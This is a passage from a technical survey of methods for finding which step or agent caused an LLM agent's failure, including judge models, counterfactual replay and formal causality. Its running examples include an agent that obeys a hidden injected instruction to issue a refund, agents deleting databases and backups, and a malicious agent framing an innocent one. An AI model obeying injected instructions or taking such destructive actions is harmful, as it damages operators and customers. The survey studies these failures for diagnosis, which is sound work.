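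The judge's accuracy fell when Deng and colleagues removed the arrows that trace the error's spread but kept the same candidate steps. The experiments with causal influence diagrams in prompts lacked this kind of control. Deng and colleagues also passed DeFA's diagnoses to a system that writes reusable instructions for an agent. The agent's accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 points higher than with that system's own analysis. This result is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on the human labels being right.

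A stronger judge may need the graph less. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 47% with a plain prompt, close to what DeFA achieved with other models, although the two tests used different sets of transcripts. A language model also builds all three graphs by reading the log, and Wang, Wu and colleagues warn that an arrow the model invents can carry an error into the final diagnosis.

### Trained tracers

In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to attribute failures, instead of prompting a general one. They labelled failed runs automatically, using counterfactual replay and injected faults, and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning. The model diagnoses a new run only by reading its transcript, but some of its training labels came from rerunning failed runs with a correction.

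It outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on Who&When. Its published step accuracies were 37.3% on short transcripts and 20.7% on long ones when it was not given the correct answer. Newer general models have since outperformed it, and Jin and colleagues could not rerun it because it isn't public.

Jin and colleagues' own method, RECAST, trains a small network on the hidden states of a 27-billion-parameter model. It found 45.4% of the steps in short transcripts and 33.3% in long ones. Its training runs came from a separate collection, so this result is better evidence than the small-model probes gave that hidden states carry a signal that transfers to new data. A version that scored each step separately did almost as well over the whole benchmark (40.5% against 41.6%). The hidden state at each step already reflects everything before it, so seeing later steps helped the network little,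 if at all.

### Injected errors

Human labelling is slow, which limits the size of benchmarks like Who&When. *Who&When Pro* (2026) produces labels automatically. It replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen point, injects an error there, and lets the run continue. This yielded 12,326 failed runs, each with a known faulty step, from 26 benchmarks covering text, images and video.

The label has a firmer basis than a reader's opinion, since the original run succeeded without the injected error. It could still be wrong, because agents act partly at random. Suppose runs continued from a given step fail 10% of the time without the injection and 60% of the time with it. Tian and Pearl's lower bound on the probability of necessity is then (0.6 − 0.1)/0.6 ≈ 0.83, so up to one in six of the failures with the injection might have happened anyway.

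Judges do far better on these runs than on Who&When. The table shows the share of steps that Jin and colleagues' methods found, and it covers only the text runs from Who&When Pro.

| Method | Who&When, short | Who&When, long | Who&When Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random step | 16.4% | 5.8% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 32.0% | 19.0% | 63.6% |
| RECAST | 45.4% | 33.3% | 91.4% |

The random row shows that the newer benchmark has fewer steps to choose from. RECAST also had the advantage of training on other runs from Who&When Pro. But neither fact explains why GPT-5.6 Luna was twice as accurate on Pro as on the short transcripts. Luna had no such training, and random guessing was only about 50% more accurate on Pro.

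An injected error can be recognisable without any diagnosis. The injection adds an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step. Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier on the words of single steps, so it could not compare a step with the rest of the run. Using only the agent's written reasoning, it found the faulty step in 95.2% of 3,276 runs from one agent system and in all 311 runs from ALFAgent, a text-game agent. GPT-4.1 read the whole transcript and found 58.8% of the ALFAgent errors. In the video runs, GPT-4.1 was right 59.8% of the time, while always guessing the last step was right 63.3% of the time.

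In ALFAgent's transcripts, another clue was that the agent's written reasoning stopped after the injected error, because the resumed steps didn't record any. Judges fine-tuned on these labels scored between 99.7% and 100%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the resumed steps without changing the error, the fine-tuned judges' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. The scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, fell by at most 9 points. A team that trains a judge on injected errors could therefore see an almost perfect score from a judge that fails on real incidents.

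Some of the clues may come from the mistake itself. An agent told to make a mistake may state it so plainly that a careful reader could spot it from that step alone. Xu and Gao could not separate this effect from traces of the injection. Either way, the injected step is easier to find than one where an agent misread a table and carried on confidently.

AFTraj allows a more direct comparison because its test set mixes 108 injected errors with 55 natural failures.

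| Method | Injected errors | Natural failures | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that sees the words of one turn | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| Probe on hidden states | 77.8% | 30.9% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% | 60.7% |

The word classifier ties with GPT-4.1 overall only because of the test's mix of injected and natural failures. Injected errors make up 66% of the test, and the probe would fall behind DeepSeek V4 Pro if they made up less than 63%. The kind of task accounts for some of the difference between scores on injected and natural failures, since every coding failure is injected and most failures in tool-using tasks are natural. Within the tool-using tasks, the classifier's gap between the two shrank from 46 points to 12, and with only 68 cases the remaining gap could be due to chance. The scores on natural failures are more relevant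 to an operator whose agents fail on their own.

Injected errors may also reverse whether the step or the type of failure is harder to identify. *VERSE* (2026) examined a coding agent's failures and found that reading a transcript identifies the type of failure far more reliably than the step. On Who&When Pro, DeFA with the model GLM-5.2 found the step in 80% of 300 runs but named the type of failure in only 41%. This reversal would be expected if injected steps stand out from the surrounding text, but the two studies also used different lists of failure types, which affects how hard the type is to name.

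## Attributing an agent's failure by re-running it with one step changed

Replay tests whether a correction would have prevented an agent's failure, which a judge reading the transcript can only predict. An investigator restores the run to an earlier point, changes one step and lets the agent continue to the end. The result can still mislead, because the agent may succeed on the second attempt by luck, and because the restored run may differ from the original in something nobody recorded.

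### Redrawing one step

Causal Agent Replay (Shah, June 2026) treats a run as a structural causal model and defines five interventions on it. The table applies them to the support agent that looked up an order and then obeyed a hidden instruction to refund it.

| Intervention | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | The agent chooses the step again from the same state | Let it decide about the refund again |
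| Action | The investigator chooses the action | Make it refuse the refund |
| Observation | The tool's result | Return an order record marked "not refundable" |
| Context | The earlier messages | Delete the hidden instruction |
| Policy | The language model, from that step on | Let another model take over after the lookup |

Shah's attribution method relies on resampling, which changes nothing except the draw. To test step k:

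1. Keep the recorded actions before step k.
2. Have the agent choose step k again, then continue to the end.
3. Repeat this many times and record the share of bad outcomes.
4. Compare that share with the recorded run, and calculate a confidence interval for the difference.

Suppose that after looking up the order, the agent decides on a refund 60% of the time, and always issues a refund it has decided on. The recorded run ended in a refund.

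| Step redrawn | Continuations that end in a refund | Change from the recorded run |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 60% | −40 points |
| Decide to refund | 60% | −40 points |
| Issue the refund | 100% | 0 |
| Write the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

The lookup was harmless, but it seems to matter as much as the decision that follows because resampling the lookup also resamples the decision. Shah's point-of-commitment rule addresses this by picking the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero. Here that step is the decision, the last point at which choosing again could still make the run succeed.

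The answer can depend on how many continuations the investigator runs. Suppose that after deciding on a refund, the agent backs out 2% of the time. With 20 continuations, this small effect at the third step will almost always go undetected, and the rule picks the decision. With 1,000, the effect is clear and the rule picks the third step, although redrawing the decision changes the outcome about 20 times as much. Requiring a minimum effect size would prevent this.

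Resampling also finds nothing when an agent makes the same mistake every time. If the agent always follows the hidden instruction, every continuation ends in a refund and no step shows an effect. The investigator then needs another intervention, such as deleting the instruction. *Before the Fall* compares the probability of failure from a given point in the run with the probability from the start. Of 25 natural failures by small open models, 13 had a point where failure became more likely, 5 were failures from the start, and 7 were too unstable under replay to classify.

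Shah validated Causal Agent Replay only on synthetic models with a planted cause. In a three-step model whose middle step decided the outcome, the method identified that step and found no significant effect at the step after it. Shah used a second model to test a separate way of splitting credit between steps. These tests show that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, but they don't measure its accuracy on real agents' failures.

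### Replacing a step with a correction

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, have a language model write K small corrections for a step, based on the earlier steps and a report of the failure. They substitute each correction and recompute everything after it. The step's causal responsibility score is

CRS(sᵢ) = 1 if at least one of the K corrected runs succeeds, and 0 otherwise.

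With K = 3, they repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) on four benchmarks covering school mathematics, Python programming, web questions and medical browsing.

Taking the best of several tries can make a step look responsible by chance. Suppose an agent that continues from an innocent step succeeds 10% of the time, whatever the correction. The chance that at least one of three tries succeeds is 1 − 0.9³ = 27%. With five tries, which Bonagiri and colleagues used in their ablations, it is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%. In a run with eight innocent steps, two or three would then look responsible on average.

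The obvious safeguard is to continue from the same point with the original step and see how often that succeeds. Bonagiri and colleagues report no such control, and their other checks don't replace it:

- Two further language models review each flagged step. A step passes if one reviewer agrees with 50% confidence, even if the other disagrees entirely. The reviewers run nothing, and the team used them only on the mathematics problems.
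- The reported "precision" of 68% to 84% counts a flagged step as correct if some replacement changed the outcome. A lucky replacement meets that definition too.
- In a repeat of the experiment on 12 failed runs, the method repaired 7, 8 and 6 of them. The repair rate is fairly stable, but a rate produced by luck could be just as stable.

However, a 10% chance of each correction working by luck can't explain most of the results. In an ablation that tried five corrections per step, at least two worked for 851 of 1,175 steps (72%). With a 10% chance of luck, that would happen for only 8% of steps that didn't cause the failure.

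Many corrections may also have succeeded because the language model that wrote them could see the right answer, though it was instructed not to use it directly. Without the answer, the share of successful corrections fell from 63% to 41% on the web questions, but barely changed in mathematics and rose in Python. Only the Python corrections were actually run. For the other three benchmarks, which supplied 354 of the 555 repairs, a language model predicted the outcome. A high score may therefore identify a step where an editor who knows the answer can insert it, which may not be the step that went wrong.

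### Testing a diagnosis several times

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, test fewer steps but repeat each test. They work with teams of agents in which an orchestrator makes plans and gives instructions. When a plan fails, the orchestrator makes another, so one run can contain several attempts with a separate mistake in each. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 runs from Who&When and doubted the human label in 14. In nine of these, the run contained several attempts. Their procedure takes this into account:

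1. A language model divides the run into attempts, one for each plan.
2. It names a suspected step in each attempt and gives a reason.
3. It turns the suspicion into an edit of the plan or of an instruction to another agent.
4. The software loads the checkpoint saved at that step, applies the edit and lets the team continue, three times in all.

The diagnosis counts as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents carried out the edit in at least two runs but made little or no progress. It is partly validated if they made clear progress without succeeding, and inconclusive otherwise. The table gives results for teams built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

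| Tasks | Edited attempts | Successful runs | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research (AssistantBench) | 72 | 17.6% | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| General questions (GAIA, all levels) | 99 | 17.6% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| General questions (GAIA, easiest level) | 63 | 27.5% | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |

On a set of mathematics problems, with a different agent framework, 49% of the edited runs succeeded.

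The refuted and inconclusive verdicts are useful because a judge that only reads the transcript can't produce them. In one case, the diagnosis was that an agent had failed to find a data file. The edit told it to open the file, but it had already done so, and the runs failed again. In another, the edit told an agent to jump to the bottom of a web page, but the agent had no tool for that. Ma and colleagues later added that tool and improved the handling of PDF files, after which three previously inconclusive cases succeeded.

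DoVer doesn't continue from the checkpoint without the edit either, so only its two-out-of-three rule guards against crediting the edit for a lucky success. How well such a rule works depends on how often agents recover without an edit. *ReplayRCA* measured this on 62 failures by picking a step at random, repeating the agent's own action and letting the agent continue. The agents succeeded 27.7% of the time, even though the benchmark included only failures that the agents tended to repeat.

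The table shows how often a change with no effect would pass under several rules. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, also counts a success if any of five continuations works. *VERSE* accepts a repair only if a second replay also succeeds.

| Rule | Used in | Passes if luck is 10% | Passes if luck is 27.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of five succeeds | CausalFlow's ablations, *Lost in Recovery* | 41% | 80% |
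| Any of three succeeds | CausalFlow's main results | 27% | 62% |
| At least two of three succeed | DoVer | 3% | 19% |
| Two out of two succeed | *VERSE* | 1% | 8% |

If useless edits passed DoVer's test 27.7% of the time, they would pass about as often as its actual edits did on the two harder sets. Re-runs may succeed by luck less often on those tasks, but only a control could show it. The rate of lucky success clearly varies between settings. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) re-ran 536 failed web tasks from the beginning and repaired at most 6.9% of them within three attempts, while a single targeted intervention repaired 20.1%.

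*ReplayRCA* includes the control in its score. For each proposed fix, the benchmark runs five continuations with the new action and five with the agent's original action at the same step, then subtracts the original action's success rate from the new action's. In one 44-step run, an agent failed to send a customer a complete email about compensation. Nine of 13 models proposed sending a better email at step 43, and their fixes succeeded in four or five of five continuations, against one of five with the original action. Another model changed the amount of a refund at step 42. None of its continuations succeeded, against three of five with the original refund, so the change made things worse. CausalFlow's score can only be 0 or 1, so it can't show that a change did harm.

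Five continuations per action is a small sample. If two actions were equally good and three of the ten runs succeeded, all three successes would come from the new action one time in 12. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) also branches a run from one state, with and without a recovery step, and reports the share of failures rescued and the share of successes spoiled. The average effect is the difference between the two, so a recovery step that rescues 30% of runs and spoils 30% has no average effect, although it would be valuable to anyone who could predict which runs it helps.

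A successful repair doesn't by itself identify the root cause. Suppose an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and refunds the wrong amount at step 40. An investigator can prevent the wrong refund by making the agent read the policy or by correcting the amount, and *ReplayRCA* gives credit for both. To find the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction prevents the failure, the investigator has to test earlier steps as well.

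*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the replay to improve the diagnosis. A language model, the auditor, identifies a suspected step and writes a patch for that error. The agent runs again with the patch, and if the outcome changes, the auditor compares the failed and successful runs before giving its final diagnosis. On four benchmarks, REFLECT located errors more accurately than other methods with the same auditor, with the largest gains on structured tool use.

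REFLECT's controls include a placebo message and a patch at the wrong step. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reports that the patched runs used temperature 0, at which a model picks its most likely next token, while the controls used temperature 0.2. The two groups therefore differ in randomness as well as in the patch.

### Whether the restored run matches the original

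These comparisons all assume that the investigator has restored the earlier state correctly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this assumption in an environment whose tools fail at random. A fixed script chose the actions, so no language model could add randomness. They saved 24 states partway through runs, restored five copies of each, and compared the copies with the run that had continued uninterrupted.

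The saved data matched exactly, and the five copies behaved identically in all 24 states. But they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

The cause was that the snapshot didn't save the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. A starting number called the seed determines the sequence, and the program reads through it in order. The original run had already used part of the sequence before the snapshot and continued from there, but each copy began again at the first number, so all five met the same wrong pattern of tool failures. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the position too, all 24 states matched the original. Re-running the recorded actions from the beginning with the same seed also worked.

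An investigator who compared the copies only with one another would have found perfect agreement. More copies wouldn't have helped because, as *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) points out, averaging can't remove a systematic shift. In a second environment, restoring a file had no effect. The software kept using a database already in memory and raised no error.

It is unclear how much such faults affect conclusions about real agents. The final grade was the same in every run because the script retried failed calls until they worked. A language model might change its plan after a failed call, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't test one. Their experiment does show that checking final grades is not enough to detect a faulty restoration.

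#### A proposed reporting standard

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who blames an agent's failure on something in its history should support the claim by running a test. The test continues the same agent from the same restored state, with only that part of the history changed. The claim can also rest on a method that uses fewer resources, if someone has validated it against such tests.

The report should also include a replay certificate, a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a separately executed reference run whose history is unedited. The kind of agreement depends on the claim:

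- A claim about what would have happened in this particular run needs exact replay. With the same random numbers, the restored run must follow the original step by step.
- A claim about how often the agent fails needs only equal rates. Restored and original runs must succeed about equally often, within a margin set in advance, over enough repetitions to tell.

Only exact replay keeps the noise of the original case, so other re-runs are interventions rather than counterfactuals on Pearl's ladder. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no measured certificate in any of the methods they reviewed, including DoVer, REFLECT and Causal Agent Replay, and haven't yet applied the full standard to an agent themselves.

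*ReplayRCA* re-executes every recorded action and checks that each result matches the original byte for byte before changing anything. *RESCUE* (2026), a method for evaluating monitors on robots, first switches off random disturbances and checks that a restored run reproduces the original continuation. *Lost in Recovery* excludes runs that its software can't replay, leaving 83 runs. This keeps bad replays out of the results, but the remaining runs may be easier. An archive that keeps only some periods has the same selection problem.

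### Hosted models and tools that can't run twice

Exact replay is often impossible with a model that runs on a provider's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one such model, and none of four answers came back the same, whereas all 34 did on a server they controlled. The sample is tiny, but this kind of variation has a known cause. Providers process many users' requests together, and the size of the group affects how the hardware rounds numbers, so answers can vary even at temperature 0. Shah notes that some leading models no longer accept a temperature setting at all.

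Luan and colleagues reran failed runs using DeepSeek V4 Flash at temperature 0. A complete rerun reproduced the original failure 68% of the time, and holding the first part of the run fixed raised this to 81%. Three replays in a row all reproduced the failure in only 52% of cases. A single successful rerun is therefore weak evidence that a change worked, and investigators can usually do no better than compare success rates with and without the change.

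Re-running the support agent with its real tools would issue another refund. Luan and colleagues avoid this for the steps before the change. Their software restarts the agents and intercepts each request to a model or tool. If the request matches the recorded one, the software returns the recorded result, so the refund isn't issued again. If it doesn't match, the replay stops.

After a step is changed, the recorded tool results soon stop matching the agent's calls. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's trial with the hosted model, 52 of 56 regenerated calls had left the recorded path. The agent then needs live tools in an isolated copy of the environment, or simulated tools like those in Shah's demonstrations. Liu and Li's *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) lists hidden state, irreversible operations and changing outside services as limits on any such comparison, and a transcript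 can't restore them.

The maintenance agent's incident is hard to replay because nobody saved the service's memory before the restart, the customers who were waiting have gone, and other engineers were changing the system at the same time. Replay is therefore much easier in a test environment than after a production incident, unless the operator took snapshots as the agent worked.

### What the agent saw and what it changed

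Even after restoring a run perfectly, the investigator must still decide what to change. Suppose the maintenance agent deletes a configuration file at step 3, and the service fails at step 12. The investigator restores the run to step 10 and edits the history so that the deletion never appears. If the file is still missing from the server, the agent's history contradicts its environment, which would never happen in practice. If the service then failed again, the investigator would learn little about whether the deletion caused the first failure.

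To measure the whole effect of the deletion, the investigator must either branch before step 3 or both restore the file and edit the history. Editing only the history measures what Pakhomov and Nijkamp call a controlled direct effect, which is the effect of what the agent reads while the world stays the same. It is the right measure for other questions, such as whether a summary of earlier messages misled the agent, because the server is the same whichever text the agent reads.

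Both kinds of effect can be large. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which models corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the same words were presented as coming from a user or a tool instead of from the model's own reasoning. They also cite ChainSWE, in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same program. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each fix from a correct version of the program, and 36.5% when they inherited their own earlier changes. A developer would respond to the first result by changing how the harness labels messages, and to the second by checking or undoing earlier changes.

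### Cost

Reliable replay requires many runs. To distinguish a 40% success rate from a 10% one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, an investigator needs about 32 continuations with the change and 32 without it. Testing every step of a 50-step run this way takes 3,200 continuations. Each covers half the run on average, so explaining one failure takes the equivalent of 1,600 complete runs.

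Bonagiri and colleagues spent only 5 to 15 US cents per successful repair, but they used three to five corrections per step and no controls, and most of their outcomes were predicted. *ReplayRCA* used small models as the failing agents because continuations with a leading model would have taken 10 to 100 times as much computation.

The usual way to reduce the number of replays is to have a judge read the transcript and then replay only the steps it suspects. Replaying three steps takes 192 continuations instead of the 3,200 needed to replay them all. But replay can only test the steps the judge picked, and the best judge in the October 2026 test on Who&When named the right step less than half the time. If the judge misses the decisive step, replay may still identify a later step as decisive, because correcting that step also makes the run succeed.

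## Failures with several causes

Replaying a run with one step changed reveals a cause only if that change would have prevented the failure. Lawyers call this the but-for test, under which an event counts as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test gives misleading answers when a failure has several causes, as two incidents at an online shop illustrate.

In the first incident, a configuration agent deletes a file that the payment service needs. In the same minute, a security agent revokes the service's database password. Either error alone is enough to take the service down. By the but-for test, neither error caused the outage, because it would still have happened if only one of them had been prevented.

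In the second incident, a backup agent deletes the shop's only backup, and a storage agent later deletes the customer database. Preventing either error would have saved the data, so by the but-for test each error is a full cause. A developer who finds one of them has no reason to look for the other.

### Defining an actual cause

An actual cause is an event that caused a particular outcome in a particular case. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell University, and Judea Pearl proposed a formal definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. Given a structural causal model and the noise of the actual case, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

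1. X had the value x, and the outcome occurred.
2. There is another value x′, and a set W of other variables, such that the outcome would not have occurred if X had been x′ and everything in W had kept its actual value.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

X can stand for several variables, and the third condition removes any that are irrelevant. When W is empty, the second condition is the but-for test.

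In the data loss, each error meets the conditions with W empty, so the data loss has two causes. In the outage, neither error meets them alone, because the other would still take the service down. Changing both prevents the outage, so the two errors together form one cause, and each is part of it. Halpern reaches the same two results for a forest fire in which lightning and a dropped match are either both necessary or each sufficient.

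The set W matters when one cause prevents another from taking effect. Suppose two agents order the deletion of the same file, and the first command deletes it before the second runs. The but-for test does not count the first command as a cause, because the second would have deleted the file anyway. Now suppose the model has a variable for whether the second command deleted anything, and W contains it. The variable stays at its actual value, "no", when we remove the first command. The file then survives, so the first command is a cause. No choice of W makes the second command a cause.

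Checking a candidate cause can take exponential time in the worst case. However, *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2020) shows that for many team plans, the computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the plan.

### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Halpern's definition gives a yes or a no. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a degree of responsibility, using an earlier version of the definition that counts each error in the outage as a cause in its own right:

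degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on the event. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six voters in the majority has a degree of 1. In the outage, the other agent's error would have to be removed before the outcome depended on either agent, so each agent's degree is 1/2. In the data loss, k is 0 and each agent's degree is 1.

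The degrees of responsibility for the data loss sum to 2, so they can't be shares of a total. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. Engineers can use the degree to measure fault tolerance, since a component with a degree of 1 is a single point of failure.

The degree of responsibility ignores the size of each contribution. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, one person leaves 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another leaves 100, and the porch collapses because it can bear only 999. Both loads were necessary, so by the formula both degrees are 1 (the paper gives 1/2). Chockler and Halpern propose weighting the variables, but the weights have no effect here because no other variable has to change for the collapse to depend on either load. If the porch could bear less than 100 pounds, either load would be enough, and the weighted degrees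 would be 0.9 and 0.1.

Blame depends on what the agent knew before it acted. Chockler and Halpern define it as the average degree of responsibility across the situations the agent considered possible, weighted by the probability it gave each one. If the storage agent was 95% sure that a backup existed, its degree of blame is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, although its degree of responsibility is 1. If it should have checked, and a check would have shown that the backup was gone, its degree of blame relative to what it should have known is 1.

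Blame can also fall on someone who did not cause the outcome. Ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a blame of 1/10.

Judging an AI agent by what it expected to happen is difficult because the transcript records what the agent read but not how likely it considered each outcome. An investigator can more easily establish what a careful agent would have checked, but must then defend that standard.

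### What the answer depends on

The same incident can have different causes in different models. Following an example of Halpern's, we can extend the outage model with a variable that is true only if the service is down because of the password alone. The service is now down if the file is missing or this variable is true. The variable was false in the actual incident because the file was missing. If we hold it at false and restore the file, the service stays up, so the deletion is now a cause by itself. Revoking the password is no longer even part of a cause.

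Halpern regards this as a strength, because the extra variable reflects which details the modeller cares about. But it is a serious weakness in disputes over responsibility, because whoever builds the model can clear the security agent by choosing which variables to include. A report that assigns responsibility should therefore include its model, so that others can try different variables.

A second objection is that people's causal judgements depend on what is normal. In an example from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. Under the definition, the antidote caused the person to survive, because the poison would have killed them without it. But the assassin would not have added the poison without the antidote. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*,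 concludes that causality must involve more than structural equations, and adds a theory of what normally happens. Investigators can then disregard a comparison with an abnormal world, such as one where the assassin adds poison without an antidote to neutralise it.

In agents' failures, this problem often arises from omissions. The shop would have kept its data if any engineer with access had stopped the storage agent. If the model has a variable for each engineer's failure to act, every one of those failures counts as a cause. Most people would blame only an engineer whose job was to watch the agent, but that judgement depends on the engineers' duties, which the causal graph doesn't contain.

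Formal definitions of responsibility can give different results even in a simple case. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) reports that Billy's degree of responsibility is 0, while a definition designed for strategic games gives both children 1/2.

Most definitions also assume that effects happen in discrete steps. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) extends the idea of a cause to effects that build up over time. In its example, the core of a nuclear plant heats by 35 degrees a second if a pipe has ruptured, by 55 if the cooling system has failed, and by 100 if both have happened. If someone measures the radiation while the core is heating and the temperature then passes a limit, blaming the last action before the effect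 would wrongly pick the measurement. The paper's test removes the suspected cause from the history, along with any actions whose effect it forestalled, and checks whether the temperature still passes the limit.

Khan and colleagues also describe an earlier definition in which every action that made the direct cause possible is also a cause. Under this definition, if an engineer repairs a failed cooling system and it fails again, the repair is a cause of the second failure, because a system that is still broken can't fail. This is a reasonable account of the history, but not a sound basis for assigning fault.

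### Sharing credit with the Shapley value

The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a team's result among its members. If the members join one at a time, each gets credit for the change in the result when it joins. A member's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of joining.

Shah applies this to the steps of an agent's run. A step "joins" when it is kept as recorded, and the agent redraws the rest. Suppose a run failed after errors at two steps, each of which goes wrong with probability 0.3 when redrawn. The table gives the probability of failure for each combination of kept and redrawn steps.

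| Steps kept as recorded | Both errors needed | Either error enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| One | 0.30 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

When both errors are needed for failure, keeping the first step as recorded raises the probability of failure by 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 if the agent redraws the second step, and by 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 if the second also stays as recorded. Both differences measure how much the first step mattered, and its Shapley value is their average, 0.455. The second step has the same value, and the two sum to 0.91, the full rise from 0.09 to 1.

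Shah tested the method on a synthetic model whose total effect was also 0.91, with a third step that had no influence. The estimated effects were 0.44 for the first step, 0.45 for the second and about 0 for the third. His simpler method, which redraws a step and everything after it, over-counts here. By the figures above, it would assign 0.91 to the first step and 0.70 to the second.

The number of possible orders grows too fast to try them all, so Shah samples random orders and pairs each with its reverse. Even so, a ten-step run with 20 sampled orders and 32 continuations per estimate takes about 7,000 continuations.

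Resampling an early step while keeping a later one as recorded can also produce an impossible run, such as a refund for an order the agent never looked up. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, points out that one agent's action often affects the outcome through the other agents' responses. Holding those responses fixed hides that part of the effect.

### What an equal share does not mean

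Two steps with equal shares of 0.455 may deserve very different treatment. The storage agent may have obeyed an attacker's hidden instruction, while the backup agent followed a retention policy that its operator wrote. Their shares would still be equal, because the calculation uses only probabilities of failure. Chockler and Halpern also leave out the agent's intentions and alternatives, though they consider both necessary for moral questions.

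Shares can conflict with ordinary ideas of fault. Suppose a failure requires errors at both steps, and the first step goes wrong 90% of the time when redrawn but the second only 30%. The Shapley values are 0.065 for the first step and 0.665 for the second. The first step gets the smaller share because redrawing it would rarely have helped. A developer who repaired only the step with the larger share would leave the more error-prone one in place.

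Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, find a similar pattern when they compare what agents did with the best they could have done. Two self-driving cars approach an icy junction, and neither brakes. Had both braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6, and the chance of a crash would still have been 0.12. Their Shapley values divide the 0.88 reduction in crash probability into 0.64 for the first car and 0.24 for the second. The car with the better grip gets the larger share because it was better able to prevent the crash. Mu and Najib say they are not formalising moral responsibility.

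### Causes and duties in teams of agents

Recent work has brought these definitions to teams built on language models. *CAM* (2026) uses actual causes to find which intermediate outputs matter most when several agents write code together. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, grade the messages that agents send one another:

1. Discard every command whose effect never reached the outcome.
2. Find the actual causes among the rest with Halpern's modified definition. A required action that an agent failed to take, such as a halt command, has its own variable.
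3. Give each cause a degree of 1/(|X| + |W|), where |X| is the number of messages in the cause and |W| the number of variables held at their actual values. Two sufficient commands get 1/2 each.
4. Replay the run without the cause to confirm that the outcome changes.

Du and Chen call an agent culpable only if it was a cause and broke a duty that the operator declared in advance. This definition doesn't require guessing what the agent believed.

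The method was tested on teams of agents that solved school mathematics problems, with faults added to some runs. In 138 of 145 failures, the causes included both the agent that made the error and the one that combined the answers. The share is this high partly because the design gave the combining agent a declared duty that, if carried out, would have prevented most failures. Still, the result shows that a label naming one agent can leave out other causes.

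A language-model judge's degrees had an average error of 0.589, compared with 0.223 for Shapley values and 0.159 for Du and Chen's method. The true degrees used to measure these errors came from Du and Chen's own definition, which favours their method. Shapley values did better with the smallest of three models.

Two simulated factory tests show weaknesses in language-model judges that rely on a transcript. In the first, two incidents left identical transcripts, but in one of them a safety lock had stopped the second command from taking effect. Anyone who reads only the transcript must give the same answer for both, so one answer will be wrong. In the second, nobody was at fault, yet the judges named a culprit in every run, even though the prompt allowed the answer "none". The judges ran on Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024, so newer ones may be less likely to blame someone wrongly.

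A malicious agent can also make an innocent one a genuine cause of harm by adopting a rule to issue the harmful command only if the innocent agent's message arrives. Without the message there would be no harm, so the innocent agent's degree of responsibility is 1. Two attacks of this general kind worked in all 600 of Du and Chen's trials. The innocent agent was never culpable, because it had broken no duty.

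The finding of culpability depends heavily on the declared duties. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of duty, the finding changed in 69.8% of cases.

### When experts disagree

The usual benchmarks for failure attribution accept only one step per transcript as the correct answer. Xia and colleagues also look for a single step, although they note that human annotators often agree little on which one it is. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces MP-Bench, a benchmark that accepts several answers. Three specialists independently examined 289 transcripts and, for each step they considered wrong, wrote down why and what the agent should have done.

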